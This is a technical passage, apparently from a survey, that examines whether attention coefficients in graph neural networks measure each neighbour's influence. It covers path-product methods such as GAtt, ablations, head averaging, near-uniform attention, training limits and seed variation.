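The first term is the effect of a change in the message with the coefficient held fixed, and the second is the effect of a change in the coefficient with the message held fixed. Several papers on transformers derive the same division. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calls the two parts the value pathway and the score pathway, and *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) calls them the value path and the weight path. Treating the coefficient as a measure of influence ignores the second term and assumes that every neighbour's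 message responds equally to a change in that neighbour's state.

The slope of the logistic function is a(1 − a), so

da_ij/dx_j = a_ij (1 − a_ij) (ds_ij/dx_j).

The slope peaks at 0.25 when the gate is 0.5, and it approaches zero as the gate approaches 0 or 1. When a_ij is close to zero, both terms of the derivative are usually small. The state of j may still matter, because a contact who becomes infected goes straight from 0 to 1, and this jump may open the gate.

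Suppose the score is −6 + 12x_j and the message is 4 + x_j. The table gives the gate and the two terms for three values of x_j.

| x_j | Gate | First term | Second term | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.15 | 1.15 |

Node j contributes about 0.01 to the aggregate while healthy and about 4.99 once infected, so infection adds 4.98. Extrapolating from the derivative at x_j = 0 gives an increase of 0.12, about a fortieth of the actual change. Using the derivative at x_j = 1 also underestimates the increase, while using the derivative in the middle overestimates it.

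The second term is nearly fifty times the first when j is healthy. *AlphaToken* (2026), a method for rating the tokens in a language model's training data, leaves out the corresponding term as an approximation, on the grounds that transformers make it smaller by dividing their scores by the square root of the dimension of the vectors they compare. The usual softmax and logistic formulas for graph attention don't include this division, so the justification doesn't apply to them.

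For softmax attention, a rise in j's share lowers the others, and the second term becomes

a_ij (m_j − z_i) (ds_ij/dx_j),

which is also the form that *AlphaToken* derives. The formula contains the difference between j's message and the aggregate, where the logistic version has (1 − a_ij) times the message. If j's message equals the aggregate, increasing j's share has no effect on the sum.

A neighbour whose message is zero can still influence the aggregate. Suppose neighbour j sends 0 and neighbour k sends 4, each with an attention share of 0.5, so the aggregate is 2. If j's score rises, k's share falls, which lowers the aggregate.

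Both formulas assume that j and i are different nodes. If i's own state changes, the scores on all edges into i can change at once, because each score depends on the receiver's features. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives the general version for transformers, which includes a token's effect on its own output.

State dependence also makes it less clear that coefficients of 0 and 1 are the readable solution. The two networks described earlier make the same predictions, though one gives every contact a coefficient of 0.8 and the other gives healthy contacts 0 and infected ones 1. In both, a healthy contact currently contributes nothing to the prediction but would raise it by 3.2 if it became infected. The coefficients of 0 and 1 correctly show which contacts are adding to i's risk now, while the uniform coefficients correctly show that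 every contact's state matters equally.

Whether the non-zero coefficients that Murphy and colleagues found on healthy contacts are wrong depends on the sense of "influence". Murphy and colleagues mean the influence of j's state. In the simplest simulation, a healthy contact's state does influence a healthy person, whose risk would be higher if that contact were infected. But if the person is already infected, the chance of recovery is the same whatever the contacts' states, so a coefficient well above zero would be misleading in either sense.

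### When the reading holds in one layer

In a single layer with one head, the coefficients can measure influence. Suppose the readout's first step reduces each message to a single number p_j, so that the prediction depends on the sum S = Σ_j a_ij p_j. If p_j is the same for all neighbours, each neighbour's contribution to S is proportional to its coefficient. If the prediction also rises in proportion to S, the effect of suppressing a neighbour's message is proportional to that coefficient too. A neighbour with a coefficient of 0.6 then has three times the influence of one with 0.2.

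The ranking can be right under weaker conditions. If all p_j are positive and none is more than twice as large as another, a neighbour with more than twice the coefficient of another always contributes more. Suppressing it also has a larger effect, even when the readout is not linear, as long as the prediction always rises with S. If some p_j are negative, the coefficients do not show which neighbours raise the prediction and which lower it.

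Readouts with many hidden units, such as those of Murphy and colleagues, reduce each message to many numbers. The coefficients then measure influence only if the messages are similar in both size and direction after multiplication by the readout's first matrix. Multiplying each coefficient by the size of its message would correct for differences in size but not in direction.

Healthy and infected contacts are unlikely to meet this condition, because an accurate network has to treat them differently somewhere. If the difference is in the messages, the coefficients do not measure the contributions. Neighbours in the same state are more likely to meet the condition. For instance, in a network with edge features, all infected contacts could send the same message, and their coefficients would show which of them contribute most to i's risk.

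All this applies to neighbours in their current states. The coefficient measures the effect of switching j from healthy to infected only if the switch leaves the coefficient unchanged and changes p_j by the same amount for every neighbour. The logistic formula allows for this if the score depends only on a fixed edge feature, and the change in S is then a_ij times a constant. If the score also depends on whether j is infected, we may learn very little about the effect from the coefficient before the switch.

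The effect of deleting an edge depends on the type of attention. With logistic attention, deletion has the same effect as suppression in a single layer, so the same conditions apply. With softmax attention, where the remaining coefficients grow, deleting the edge from j lowers S by

a_ij (p_j − S) / (1 − a_ij).

With softmax, if all neighbours have the same p_j, their weighted average S also equals p_j. Deleting any single edge then has no effect, whatever its coefficient, provided that at least one other neighbour remains. Having the same p_j for all neighbours is also the condition that makes the coefficients proportional to the effect of suppression.

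## Several layers and heads: combining coefficients along paths

Even if a coefficient measures influence within its own layer, it can't measure influence on the output of a network with several layers. Such a network uses the same edge more than once, with a different coefficient each time, and the later coefficients scale features that already depend on the earlier ones. Getting a single number per edge requires combining these coefficients, and the usual methods (averaging them or taking the largest) don't match how the network combines them.

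### The same edge at several depths

Shin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a two-layer network and an artificial infection graph. Node 27 receives messages from nodes 6, 40 and 75, and from itself through a self-loop. Node 40 receives messages from nodes 32, 53 and 70, and from itself.

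We can trace the prediction for node 27 backwards through the layers. The second layer combines the features of nodes 6, 40, 75 and 27, and the first layer computed each node's features from that node's neighbours. This gives a computation tree with node 27 at the root, four nodes on the level below and thirteen on the bottom level. The same node or edge can appear in several places in the tree.

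The edge from node 40 to node 27, the root, appears twice. In the second layer, it carries node 40's message directly to the output with a coefficient of 0.25. In the first layer, its coefficient is 0.9, but the message then passes through node 27's self-loop in the second layer. The self-loop has a coefficient of only 0.25, so the coefficient for the whole path is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

The edge from 70 to 40 appears once, in the first layer. Its second-layer coefficient has no effect on node 27, because there is no third layer to pass on node 40's updated features, but an average over layers still includes that coefficient.

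Shin and colleagues report that earlier comparisons of explanation methods used this average. PyTorch Geometric, a popular software library, takes the maximum by default, first over heads and then over layers (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer*). For the edge from 40 to 27, the average is 0.575 and the maximum is 0.9. The library's function also discards the coefficients of the self-loops that the attention layers add, so its result cannot reflect the shrinkage from 0.9 to 0.225.

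### Multiplying the weights along each path

The method that Shin and colleagues propose, GAtt, finds every occurrence of an edge in the computation tree. It multiplies the coefficient of each occurrence by all the coefficients between there and the root, then adds up the products. For the edge from 40 to 27, this gives

0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475.

The edge from 70 to 40 would get only 0.225 even if its first-layer coefficient were 0.9, because its single path goes through a second-layer coefficient of 0.25.

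Nobody has to draw the tree to calculate this. Let A^(l) be the matrix for layer l with a_ij in row i and column j, and zeros where there is no edge. For a network with L layers and a target node v, the score of the edge from j to i is

GAtt_v(j→i) = Σ_l P^(l)_vi a_ij^(l), where P^(l) = A^(L) A^(L−1) … A^(l+1).

The entry P^(l)_vi is the total weight of all paths from i to v through the layers after l. For the last layer, P is the identity matrix, so only edges into v count.

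With softmax attention, the GAtt scores for each target node, summed over all edges including self-loops, equal the number of layers. Like the attention coefficients, the scores are shares of a fixed total, so they can't show how much the neighbourhood as a whole matters to a prediction.

The score describes an edge rather than the node that sends information along it. By the second layer, node 40's features combine its own original features with those of its neighbours. If node 40 gives itself a coefficient of 0.2 in the first layer, its original features have a total path weight of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.275 at node 27. The remaining 0.2 of the edge's score comes from nodes 32, 53 and 70, whose information travels over the same edge.

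Multiplying all the layers' matrices gives these totals for every pair of nodes. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) proposes this for graph networks and graph transformers.

A proof by Xu and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect path products to be related to influence. They studied networks that take a plain average over neighbours, and defined influence as sensitivity. They proved that a node's expected share of the influence on v equals the probability that a random walk from v ends at that node, provided that every path through the network's ReLUs is equally likely to be active. This probability is a sum of products along paths. They add that unequal weights bias the walk towards some neighbours. However, substituting attention coefficients into the proof treats them as constants, although they change with the features.

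GAtt's path weights also leave out the messages. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much an edge in one layer contributes to the output of a network without nonlinear functions. The contribution is a product of three factors: the effect of the receiver's new features on the output, the effect of the sender's features on the receiver's, and the sender's features themselves. The contributions of all the edges in that layer add up exactly to the output. If we hold the attention coefficients fixed, the same calculation for an attention network contains GAtt's path weights, along with the message matrices and the features.

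GAtt leaves those out. An edge gets the same score whether its message is large, small or zero, and the score can never be negative. Like the single coefficient, GAtt therefore can't show when messages cancel each other out.

### Tests on real networks

Shin and colleagues tested GAtt on seven datasets: four citation networks and three networks of web pages from university computer science departments. For each dataset, they trained single-head networks with two and three layers and picked 100 target nodes at random. For every edge that could affect a target, they set its raw attention score to zero before the softmax and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. If GAtt works, edges with high GAtt scores should produce large falls.

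For two-layer networks of the original design, the correlation between GAtt and the fall in confidence ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across the seven datasets. For plain averaging, the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.37. GAtt's results were similar for three-layer networks.

The correlations were far lower for GATv2, which lets different receivers rank the same neighbours differently. They were also low for SuperGAT, which has two variants. One computes the score from the dot product of the two nodes' messages, and the other multiplies the original score by a function of that dot product. The table gives the results for two-layer networks on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers.

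| Design | Fall in confidence: GAtt | Fall in confidence: average | Changed prediction: GAtt | Changed prediction: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| GATv2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| SuperGAT, dot product | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| SuperGAT, mixed | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The last two columns give the probability that an edge whose alteration changed the network's predicted class has a higher score than an edge whose alteration did not. Random scores would give 0.5. Shin and colleagues consider this the most important measure in practice, and GAtt does well on it for every design.

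But very few alterations may have changed a prediction. Random scores should average about 0.5 on this measure, yet they averaged 0.13 for the two-layer GATv2 on one citation network, which is very unlikely unless only a handful of edges changed the prediction. A method can do well here by giving high scores to a few edges close to the target, even if it ranks the rest badly.

Even the high correlations for the original design may depend heavily on a few edges. On the largest dataset, a citation network of about 169,000 papers, the ordinary correlation for the two-layer network was 0.78, but the rank correlation was only 0.26. On this dataset, GAtt seems to identify the edges with the largest effects but not to rank the others very well.

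Shin and colleagues attribute the weak results for GATv2 to its attention mechanism. In the original GAT design, a neighbour's rank doesn't depend on the receiving node, and they think this makes the coefficients behave more predictably. That may be right, but it would mean the coefficients are easiest to interpret in the design that Brody and colleagues regard as defective.

### Tests with known answers

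Two artificial datasets come with a list of the edges that should matter. In the Infection dataset, the network predicts how many steps each node is from the nearest infected one, and the correct edges are those on the shortest path between them. In BA-Shapes, the network identifies a node's position in small house-shaped groups attached to a larger graph, and the correct edges are those of the house. Shin and colleagues again measured how often a correct edge scores higher than an incorrect one, this time in three-layer networks.

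On Infection, GAtt scored 0.998 for the original design, against 0.879 for plain averaging. For GATv2, GAtt scored 0.863 and plain averaging 0.472, slightly worse than guessing. On BA-Shapes, GAtt scored 0.96 for both designs, and plain averaging scored 0.80 and 0.79. GAtt also beat all seven other explanation methods on Infection, but on BA-Shapes one of them did better and a simple gradient did about equally well.

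The Infection result is good evidence that the original design's coefficients contain information beyond distance from the target. If only one of a target's several neighbours lies on the path to the infection, distance can't identify which one. The BA-Shapes result is less convincing because the correct edges are mostly close to the target, and Shin and colleagues observed that GAtt favours close edges even within a house.

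On Infection, the three-layer GATv2 classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly and the original design 92.7%, yet GAtt recovered the correct paths much better from the original design. GATv2 must have been using the information on those paths in some form, since its answers were almost always right, so the problem is probably in reading its coefficients as influence.

### A score of zero is not a weight of zero

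The tests on real networks also have a problem with how they alter an edge. Shin and colleagues set the edge's raw score to zero, which they describe as a way to reduce its effect without removing it. In the first version of the paper, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), they called this "attention erasure". They did not delete edges, because a network may behave oddly on graphs unlike those it trained on. They also did not set coefficients to zero after the softmax, because the coefficients around the node would no longer sum to 1.

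However, softmax turns a score of zero into exp(0) = 1 before dividing, which can be larger or smaller than the exponential of the original score. In the earlier example, three neighbours had scores of 1.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and coefficients of 0.67, 0.20 and 0.12. Setting the first score to zero lowers its coefficient to 0.32. Setting only the second to zero lowers its coefficient to 0.16, and setting only the third to zero raises its coefficient to 0.15. An edge whose score was already zero would appear to have no influence, however much the prediction depended on it, because setting its score to zero changes nothing.

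The problem is worse if we first add 10 to all three scores, which changes none of the coefficients or predictions. Setting the first score to zero then gives that neighbour a coefficient of about 0.00002, practically deleting it. If we subtract 10 instead, setting the score to zero gives the neighbour nearly all the weight. The test can therefore produce opposite results for two networks with identical coefficients and predictions.

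The procedure changes the other coefficients and still leaves the neighbour's message with a positive weight, so it is neither message suppression nor edge deletion, the two interventions that Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish. The experiments may have differed slightly from the paper's description. The overview of the published *Source code for GAtt* lists three demonstrations and functions for computing the scores, but no code for this test.

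The procedure might also explain part of the gap between the designs. In the original design, LeakyReLU shrinks negative scores to a fifth of their size, so setting one to zero usually changes little. GATv2 has no such step at the end, so setting a very negative score to zero could give that edge much more weight. But the mixed variant of SuperGAT also shrinks negative scores, and its correlation is still only 0.13. Repeating the tests with message suppression and edge deletion would help show whether the procedure contributes to the gap.

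### How much comes from the graph alone

Unlike plain averaging, GAtt adds up all occurrences of an edge and multiplies each by the later coefficients. Shin and colleagues removed these two features one at a time. The table gives the correlations with the fall in confidence for the original design.

| Dataset and layers | GAtt | Sum without later coefficients | Mean over occurrences | Plain average over layers |
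|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cora, 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer, 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Citeseer, 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Pubmed, 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Pubmed, 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

On Cora with two layers, adding up the coefficients of an edge's occurrences gives 0.77. Unlike the plain average, this sum counts an edge into the target in both layers and an edge one step further away only in the first. Most of the improvement from 0.18 to 0.85 therefore comes from knowing where an edge is in the tree.

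Multiplying by the later coefficients matters more with three layers, where leaving them out reduces the correlation on Pubmed from 0.85 to 0.42. Products of equal coefficients would also shrink along longer paths, so this effect may not be due to the learned attention. If every node in the earlier example gave equal coefficients to all its inputs, the edge from 40 to 27 would get 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.31 and the edge from 70 to 40 would get 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06, so the closer edge would still score five times as high.

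The obvious control is to run GAtt with equal coefficients in place of the learned ones. Shin and colleagues do not report this, and every version in their ablation keeps the learned coefficients. They do show that close edges appear more often in the computation tree, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between distance and number of appearances on Cora. However, this correlation comes from the graph, so it would be the same even if the network's attention were useless.

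Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" if one combines the coefficients properly, which seems too strong. GAtt is clearly better than plain averaging, and the Infection results show that it can recover the right paths from the original attention design. But the correlations are low for every other design they tested, and even the high ones may reflect distance more than attention. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically studied how GAtt interacts with different attention designs.

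### Heads with opposite roles

GAtt needs one coefficient per edge and layer, so for networks with several heads, Shin and colleagues average the coefficients across heads before multiplying them along paths. As they increased the number of heads from one to eight, the correlation in three-layer networks fell from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed. It changed little in two-layer networks. They suggest that the larger networks may contain heads that do nothing useful.

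Averaging coefficients across heads can hide what the heads do, even when all of them are useful. Suppose person i has an infected colleague j and a friend k who hands out masks. One head gives j a coefficient of 0.9 and k a coefficient of 0.1, and adds each coefficient to i's predicted risk. A second head reverses the coefficients and subtracts them from the risk. The colleague then contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the friend contributes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. But both have an average coefficient of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.9, so neither the average nor the maximum distinguishes j from k.

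Heads sometimes specialise in practice, as in the Digg examples from *DeepInf*. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* compares heads to different types of relationship between nodes, but combines them within each layer before multiplying the layers.

Shin and colleagues also checked whether the choice of head mattered in their own three-layer networks with four heads. They computed GAtt from only one head per layer and compared the results for different choices. The correlations had a standard deviation of at most 0.0003, so they conclude that the heads probably had very similar coefficients. If so, averaging over heads did no harm in these networks, but the experiment can't show what effect it has when heads differ.

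With several layers, averaging over heads also loses information about which heads the network combines. Multiplying the averaged coefficients of two layers gives the same result as computing the product for every combination of heads and averaging the products, so it weights all combinations equally, although the network may not. Suppose one of two first-layer heads gives the edge from node 70 to node 40 a coefficient of 1, the other gives it 0, and the second layer uses only the output of the head with 0. Node 70 then has no influence on node 27 through node 40, even though the averaged first-layer coefficient is 0.5.

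Keeping the heads separate would avoid this, but the number of head combinations grows quickly with each layer. The three-layer protein model of Veličković and colleagues has 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 combinations for every path. Finding out which combinations matter, and whether they raise or lower a prediction, would still require the message matrices that GAtt leaves out.

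## What training lets the coefficients learn

In some trained networks, a node gives nearly the same coefficient to every neighbour, so the coefficients can't distinguish useful neighbours from useless ones. In others, neighbours irrelevant to the right answer keep substantial weight. The data explain much of this, and so do limits on how far training can move the attention parameters.

### Near-uniform attention

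In *A Statistical Characterization of Attentions in Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2019) trained the original design 100 times on each of three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and 10 times on a set of protein networks.

To measure how evenly a node spreads its coefficients, they used entropy:

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij.

Entropy is highest when all coefficients are equal. Four coefficients of 0.25 give 1.39, while 0.7 and three times 0.1 give 0.94. The maximum rises with the number of neighbours, so Li and colleagues compared the entropies of all nodes with those that plain averaging would produce on the same graph. (Entropy can also serve as a training penalty, which *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) uses to push coefficients away from uniform.)

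On all three citation networks, the learned coefficients were nearly equal around each node. On Cora, the largest and smallest coefficients around a node differed by an average of 0.006 in the first layer and 0.007 in the second. On the protein data, the coefficients became more concentrated in deeper layers, and different heads concentrated on different neighbours.

On the protein data, the coefficients were more concentrated when Li and colleagues trained on 79% of the nodes than when they trained on 5%. Lack of training data doesn't seem to explain the citation results, though, because those coefficients stayed near uniform even when 60% of the sampled subgraphs were available for training. A simple classifier identified which dataset a subgraph came from with 97.4% accuracy, using only summary statistics of the coefficients.

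Li and colleagues also computed how sensitive each node's new features were to each neighbour's old features. On the citation networks, these sensitivities were spread about as evenly as the coefficients. The formula makes this likely, because if the coefficients barely respond to the features, the sensitivity to neighbour j is a_ij times a matrix that is the same for all neighbours. On the protein data, the distributions of sensitivities and coefficients clearly differed.

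Even so, near-uniform coefficients don't show that neighbours matter equally. In the earlier cancellation example, a healthy and an infected contact had the same coefficient, but only the infected one affected the prediction.

Later work confirms that what the coefficients learn depends heavily on the dataset. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) replaced the softmax in GATv2 with a function controlled by a learned number q. At q = 1, where training starts, the function is the ordinary softmax. Above 1, it can produce coefficients of exactly zero. On Cora, q ended at 1.000 in twelve of thirteen training set-ups. On Roman-Empire, a benchmark where linked nodes mostly belong to different classes, q rose well above 1 and 42% of the coefficients became zero.

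The Cora result fits the 2019 finding but adds little to it. If the scores around a node are nearly equal, every value of q gives nearly the same coefficients, so changing q barely lowers the training loss.

On Roman-Empire, the zeros affected the trained network's accuracy, which fell from 72.4% to 65.4% after a switch back to the ordinary softmax without retraining. It is less clear that the network had cut off the right neighbours. Da Costa and Modenesi report that among edges with a zero in every head, only 9.3% in the first layer and 1.0% in the second joined nodes of the same class, compared with 43.3% of all edges.

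That comparison looks misleading. The dataset's reported homophily, roughly the share of links within a class, is 0.05. The 43.3% figure probably includes self-loops, which always join a node to its own class. If so, the edges the first layer cut off were no less likely than ordinary edges to join nodes of the same class. The percentages also come from only 27 and 78 labelled edges per run, because very few edges had a zero in every head. A zero in one head is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the edge.

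### When features are too noisy to separate neighbours

In *Graph Attention Retrospective*, Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) studied when attention can separate useful edges from useless ones. They used artificial graphs generated by the contextual stochastic block model. Each graph has n nodes in two classes of about equal size. Two nodes share an edge with probability p if they belong to the same class and q if they don't. A node's features are the mean of its class, μ for one class and −μ for the other, plus random noise with standard deviation σ.

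If p is larger than q, a good attention mechanism should give large coefficients to neighbours in the same class and small ones to the rest. If q is larger, the reverse also works. Whether this is possible depends on how the length of μ compares with σ√(ln n). The square root appears because the largest of n random noise values is typically about σ√(2 ln n), which is 3.7σ for a thousand nodes and 5.3σ for a million. When the class means are much further than this from the midpoint between them, practically no node has features that look like the other class's.

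Fountoulakis and colleagues call this the easy regime. They constructed a mechanism for it that gives an edge a positive score if both nodes' features lie on the same side of the midpoint, and a negative score otherwise. Same-class neighbours then get nearly equal shares of the attention, and the others get almost none. A single head of the original design can't do this, because it ranks neighbours in the same order for every receiver and the two classes need opposite orders.

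Attention is guaranteed to find the right neighbours only in the easy regime, where a linear classifier can label every node correctly from its own features, without using the graph.

In the hard regime, the distance is κσ, where κ is at most on the order of √(ln n). Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that in this regime every attention mechanism based on the two nodes' features misjudges a share of at least 2(1 − Φ(κ))² of the edges between classes, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This minimum is 5% for κ = 1 and 19% for κ = 0.5. If κ is below √(2 ln n) and there are enough edges between the classes, at least one mistake is almost certain.

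They also proved that in the original design, if κ and the attention parameters stay bounded as the graph grows, nearly every node gives at least 90% of its neighbours in each class a coefficient within a constant factor of an equal share. That factor could be 2 or 3, so the theorem allows much more variation than Li and colleagues observed on Cora. Still, it describes a second way near-uniform coefficients can mislead. Neighbours from the wrong class shift the prediction in the wrong direction, but they get about the same weight as the others because the features don't distinguish them.

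If the features are noisy enough, the network misclassifies some nodes even when the attention mechanism computes its coefficients from exact information about which edges join nodes of the same class.

Fountoulakis and colleagues set the attention parameters by hand in both their theory and their experiments. Their impossibility results also apply to trained networks, but their positive results show only that good coefficients exist, and training may not find them. *Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* (2026) has the same limitation. It proves that a specially designed attention mechanism can beat plain averaging when features are noisy and some edges are spurious.

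Near-uniform coefficients can also be the best choice. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of graph, with one feature per node, and compares structure noise, (p + q)/(p − q), with feature noise, σ/μ. The attention mechanism gives an edge the score t if the two nodes' features have the same sign, and −t otherwise. When structure noise is larger, attention improves classification, and a larger t works better. When feature noise is larger, plain averaging works better than attention.

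One likely reason is that a node whose own feature has the wrong sign gives more weight to neighbours with the same wrong sign, which reinforces the error. Plain averaging lets the errors cancel.

High homophily may partly explain the near-uniform coefficients on the citation networks. Da Costa and Modenesi list homophily values of 0.74 to 0.81 for these networks, so most neighbours are about the same topic and averaging them all is reasonable. Near-uniform coefficients there do not necessarily mean that training failed.

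### Neighbours that training fails to switch off

Sometimes the neighbours are useless and the network should rely on the node's own features. Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that attention can do this on any graph from their model, by giving nearly all the weight to the self-loop. Their proof uses attention parameters whose scale grows faster than the number of nodes, although smaller ones may be enough in practice. In *GATE*, Mustafa and Burkholz argue that large attention parameters are hard to reach through training.

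Suppose two linked nodes i and j should each give the other almost no attention. Then s_ij must be well below s_ii, and s_ji must be well below s_jj. In the original design, the first condition requires t_j < t_i and the second requires t_i < t_j, so a single head cannot meet both.

GATv2 can meet both, but it needs larger attention parameters or features to do so. In the earlier example with one feature per node, the score was −0.8 times the distance between the two features. A node's score for itself is therefore 0, and its score for another node at a distance of 1 is −0.8. The other node's coefficient is then 45% of the node's own. Reducing this to 1% would require attention parameters about 5.8 times as large, unless the features grew.

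The obstacle is a conservation law that Mustafa and colleagues derived from the rescaling described earlier. Take one hidden unit in any layer except the last. Let w_in be the weights that lead into it, w_out the weights that lead out of it into the next layer, and α its attention parameter. Multiplying w_in by a positive number and dividing α and w_out by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. The training loss is therefore flat in that direction, and gradient descent never moves along it. If the training steps are infinitely small, it follows that

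|w_in|² − α² − |w_out|² = constant.

For example, suppose |w_in|² and |w_out|² both start at 2 and α starts at 0, as in one of the starting schemes that Mustafa and colleagues propose. The constant is then 0, so for α to reach 5.8, |w_in|² has to exceed |w_out|² by about 34. These weights can't grow freely, because they also have to produce outputs of the right size, especially when the network has many layers.

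The law is exact only for infinitely small steps. Ordinary learning rates, momentum and weight decay all break it to some extent, though Mustafa and colleagues found that it held approximately in their experiments. The law also allows large attention parameters. The argument from the law to the claim that networks can't switch neighbours off is informal, so the claim depends largely on the experiments.

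GATE changes GATv2 by using one set of attention parameters for the self-loop and another for the neighbours. Small parameters are then enough to make a neighbour's coefficient much smaller than node i's own. For example, if a hidden unit has the value 2.3 for both i and a neighbour, a parameter of 1 for the self-loop and −1 for neighbours gives scores of 2.3 and −2.3, so the neighbour's coefficient is 1% of i's own.

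Mustafa and Burkholz tested this on the Cora graph, randomly assigning each node one of seven labels. Each node's features encoded its label directly, so its neighbours' features added only noise. The table gives the test accuracy. The GATv2 ranges cover two versions, with and without a shared matrix for sender and receiver.

| Layers | GATv2 | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4–99.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 52.8–61.7% | 99.9% |
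| 5 | 32.1–35.1% | 99.9% |

The good result for one layer fits the theory, because that layer is also the last, and the conservation law doesn't apply to the last layer. With more layers, GATv2 kept giving weight to neighbours that were irrelevant by construction.

Training can therefore leave a moderate coefficient on a useless neighbour. Such a coefficient isn't evidence that j carries information about i, but it may still reflect j's influence on the model's output. Accuracy fell because the neighbours' features entered the predictions and distorted them.

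GATE also did better than GATv2 on a task where the labels depended only on the neighbours. With labels based on three rounds of message passing, four-layer networks reached 89.0% with GATE and 75.9% with GATv2. The advantage was much smaller in the simplest version of the task, where one-layer networks reached 93.5% with GATE and 92.3% with GATv2.

The results on real data were mixed. On Roman-Empire, GATv2 reached 26.1%, a network that ignored the graph reached 65.1%, and GATE reached 75.6%. On Amazon-Ratings, GATE reached 45.7% and GATv2 reached 45.6%.

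The gap on Roman-Empire is large partly because the networks had five or ten layers and lacked the usual additions, such as skip connections and normalisation. With those two additions, graph attention reached 80.9%. A variant that also processes each node's own features separately reached 88.8%, against 89.8% for the matching version of GATE. The two-layer GATv2 of da Costa and Modenesi reached 71.0%. Being unable to switch neighbours off seems to reduce accuracy most in deep networks where a node's own features have no other route to the output.

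A skip connection can carry a node's features past the attention layer, whatever the coefficient on the node's self-loop. When it does, that coefficient no longer shows how much the node relies on its own features.

### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random numbers, so a different random seed can lead to different coefficients. Researchers first noticed this in text models. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) compared models trained from eight seeds and found that the attention weights were surprisingly stable on a dataset of sentiment labels but fairly arbitrary for one class of a diabetes dataset. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found that attention could be extremely unstable, depending on the dataset.

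For graphs, there is little direct evidence. *Interpretable high-order knowledge graph neural network for predicting synthetic lethality* examines a model that predicts which pairs of genes a cancer cell cannot survive losing together. The model's attention weights for one gene pair had visibly different distributions across three seeds. The comparison covers only that pair and comes from a paper that proposes a rival method.

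Fixing the random seed may not be enough to reproduce the coefficients. *How Much Does Fusion Design Matter?* repeated five runs of a traffic model with graph attention, using the same seeds, and every result differed from the original. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, changed by 0.02 on average and by up to 0.04. A version without the graph part reproduced its results exactly. The experiment didn't compare coefficients, but they were very unlikely to be identical, since the predictions differed.

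da Costa and Modenesi give an example of what can go wrong with a single run. In an earlier version of their work, q on Roman-Empire seemed to rise with the number of a node's neighbours, with a correlation of 0.27, which suggested that the network cut off more neighbours where there were more to choose from. Over ten seeds, the correlation was weak and had the opposite sign, and they withdrew the interpretation.

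In the 100 runs on Cora by Li and colleagues, the first-layer coefficients were nearly uniform every time. The gap between a node's largest and smallest coefficient averaged 0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across runs. With a gap this small, tiny differences between runs could still change which neighbour has the largest coefficient, and an average over all nodes would not reveal it.

None of these studies compares how the coefficients rank each node's neighbours across seeds for a whole graph, though this test would take little compute. If two runs make the same predictions but rank the neighbours differently, the ranking can't be a fact about the data. Each ranking could still accurately describe its own network, since two networks can reach the same prediction by relying on different neighbours.

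## Tests of coefficients against known interactions and model behaviour

The best-known dispute over whether attention explains predictions began in 2019 and concerned text models. Researchers have also compared attention coefficients with the true interactions in simulated epidemics, systems of springs, artificial traffic scenes and molecules. Good agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that the coefficients describe what the network computes.

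### The dispute over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In each model, an encoder turned every word into a feature vector, softmax attention took a weighted sum of these vectors, and an output layer turned the sum into a prediction. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, which reads a text forwards and backwards, so each word's vector also contains information about the words around it. For comparison, they also used an encoder that processes each word separately.

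In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which removes a word, runs the whole model again and records the change in the prediction. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by each measure using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

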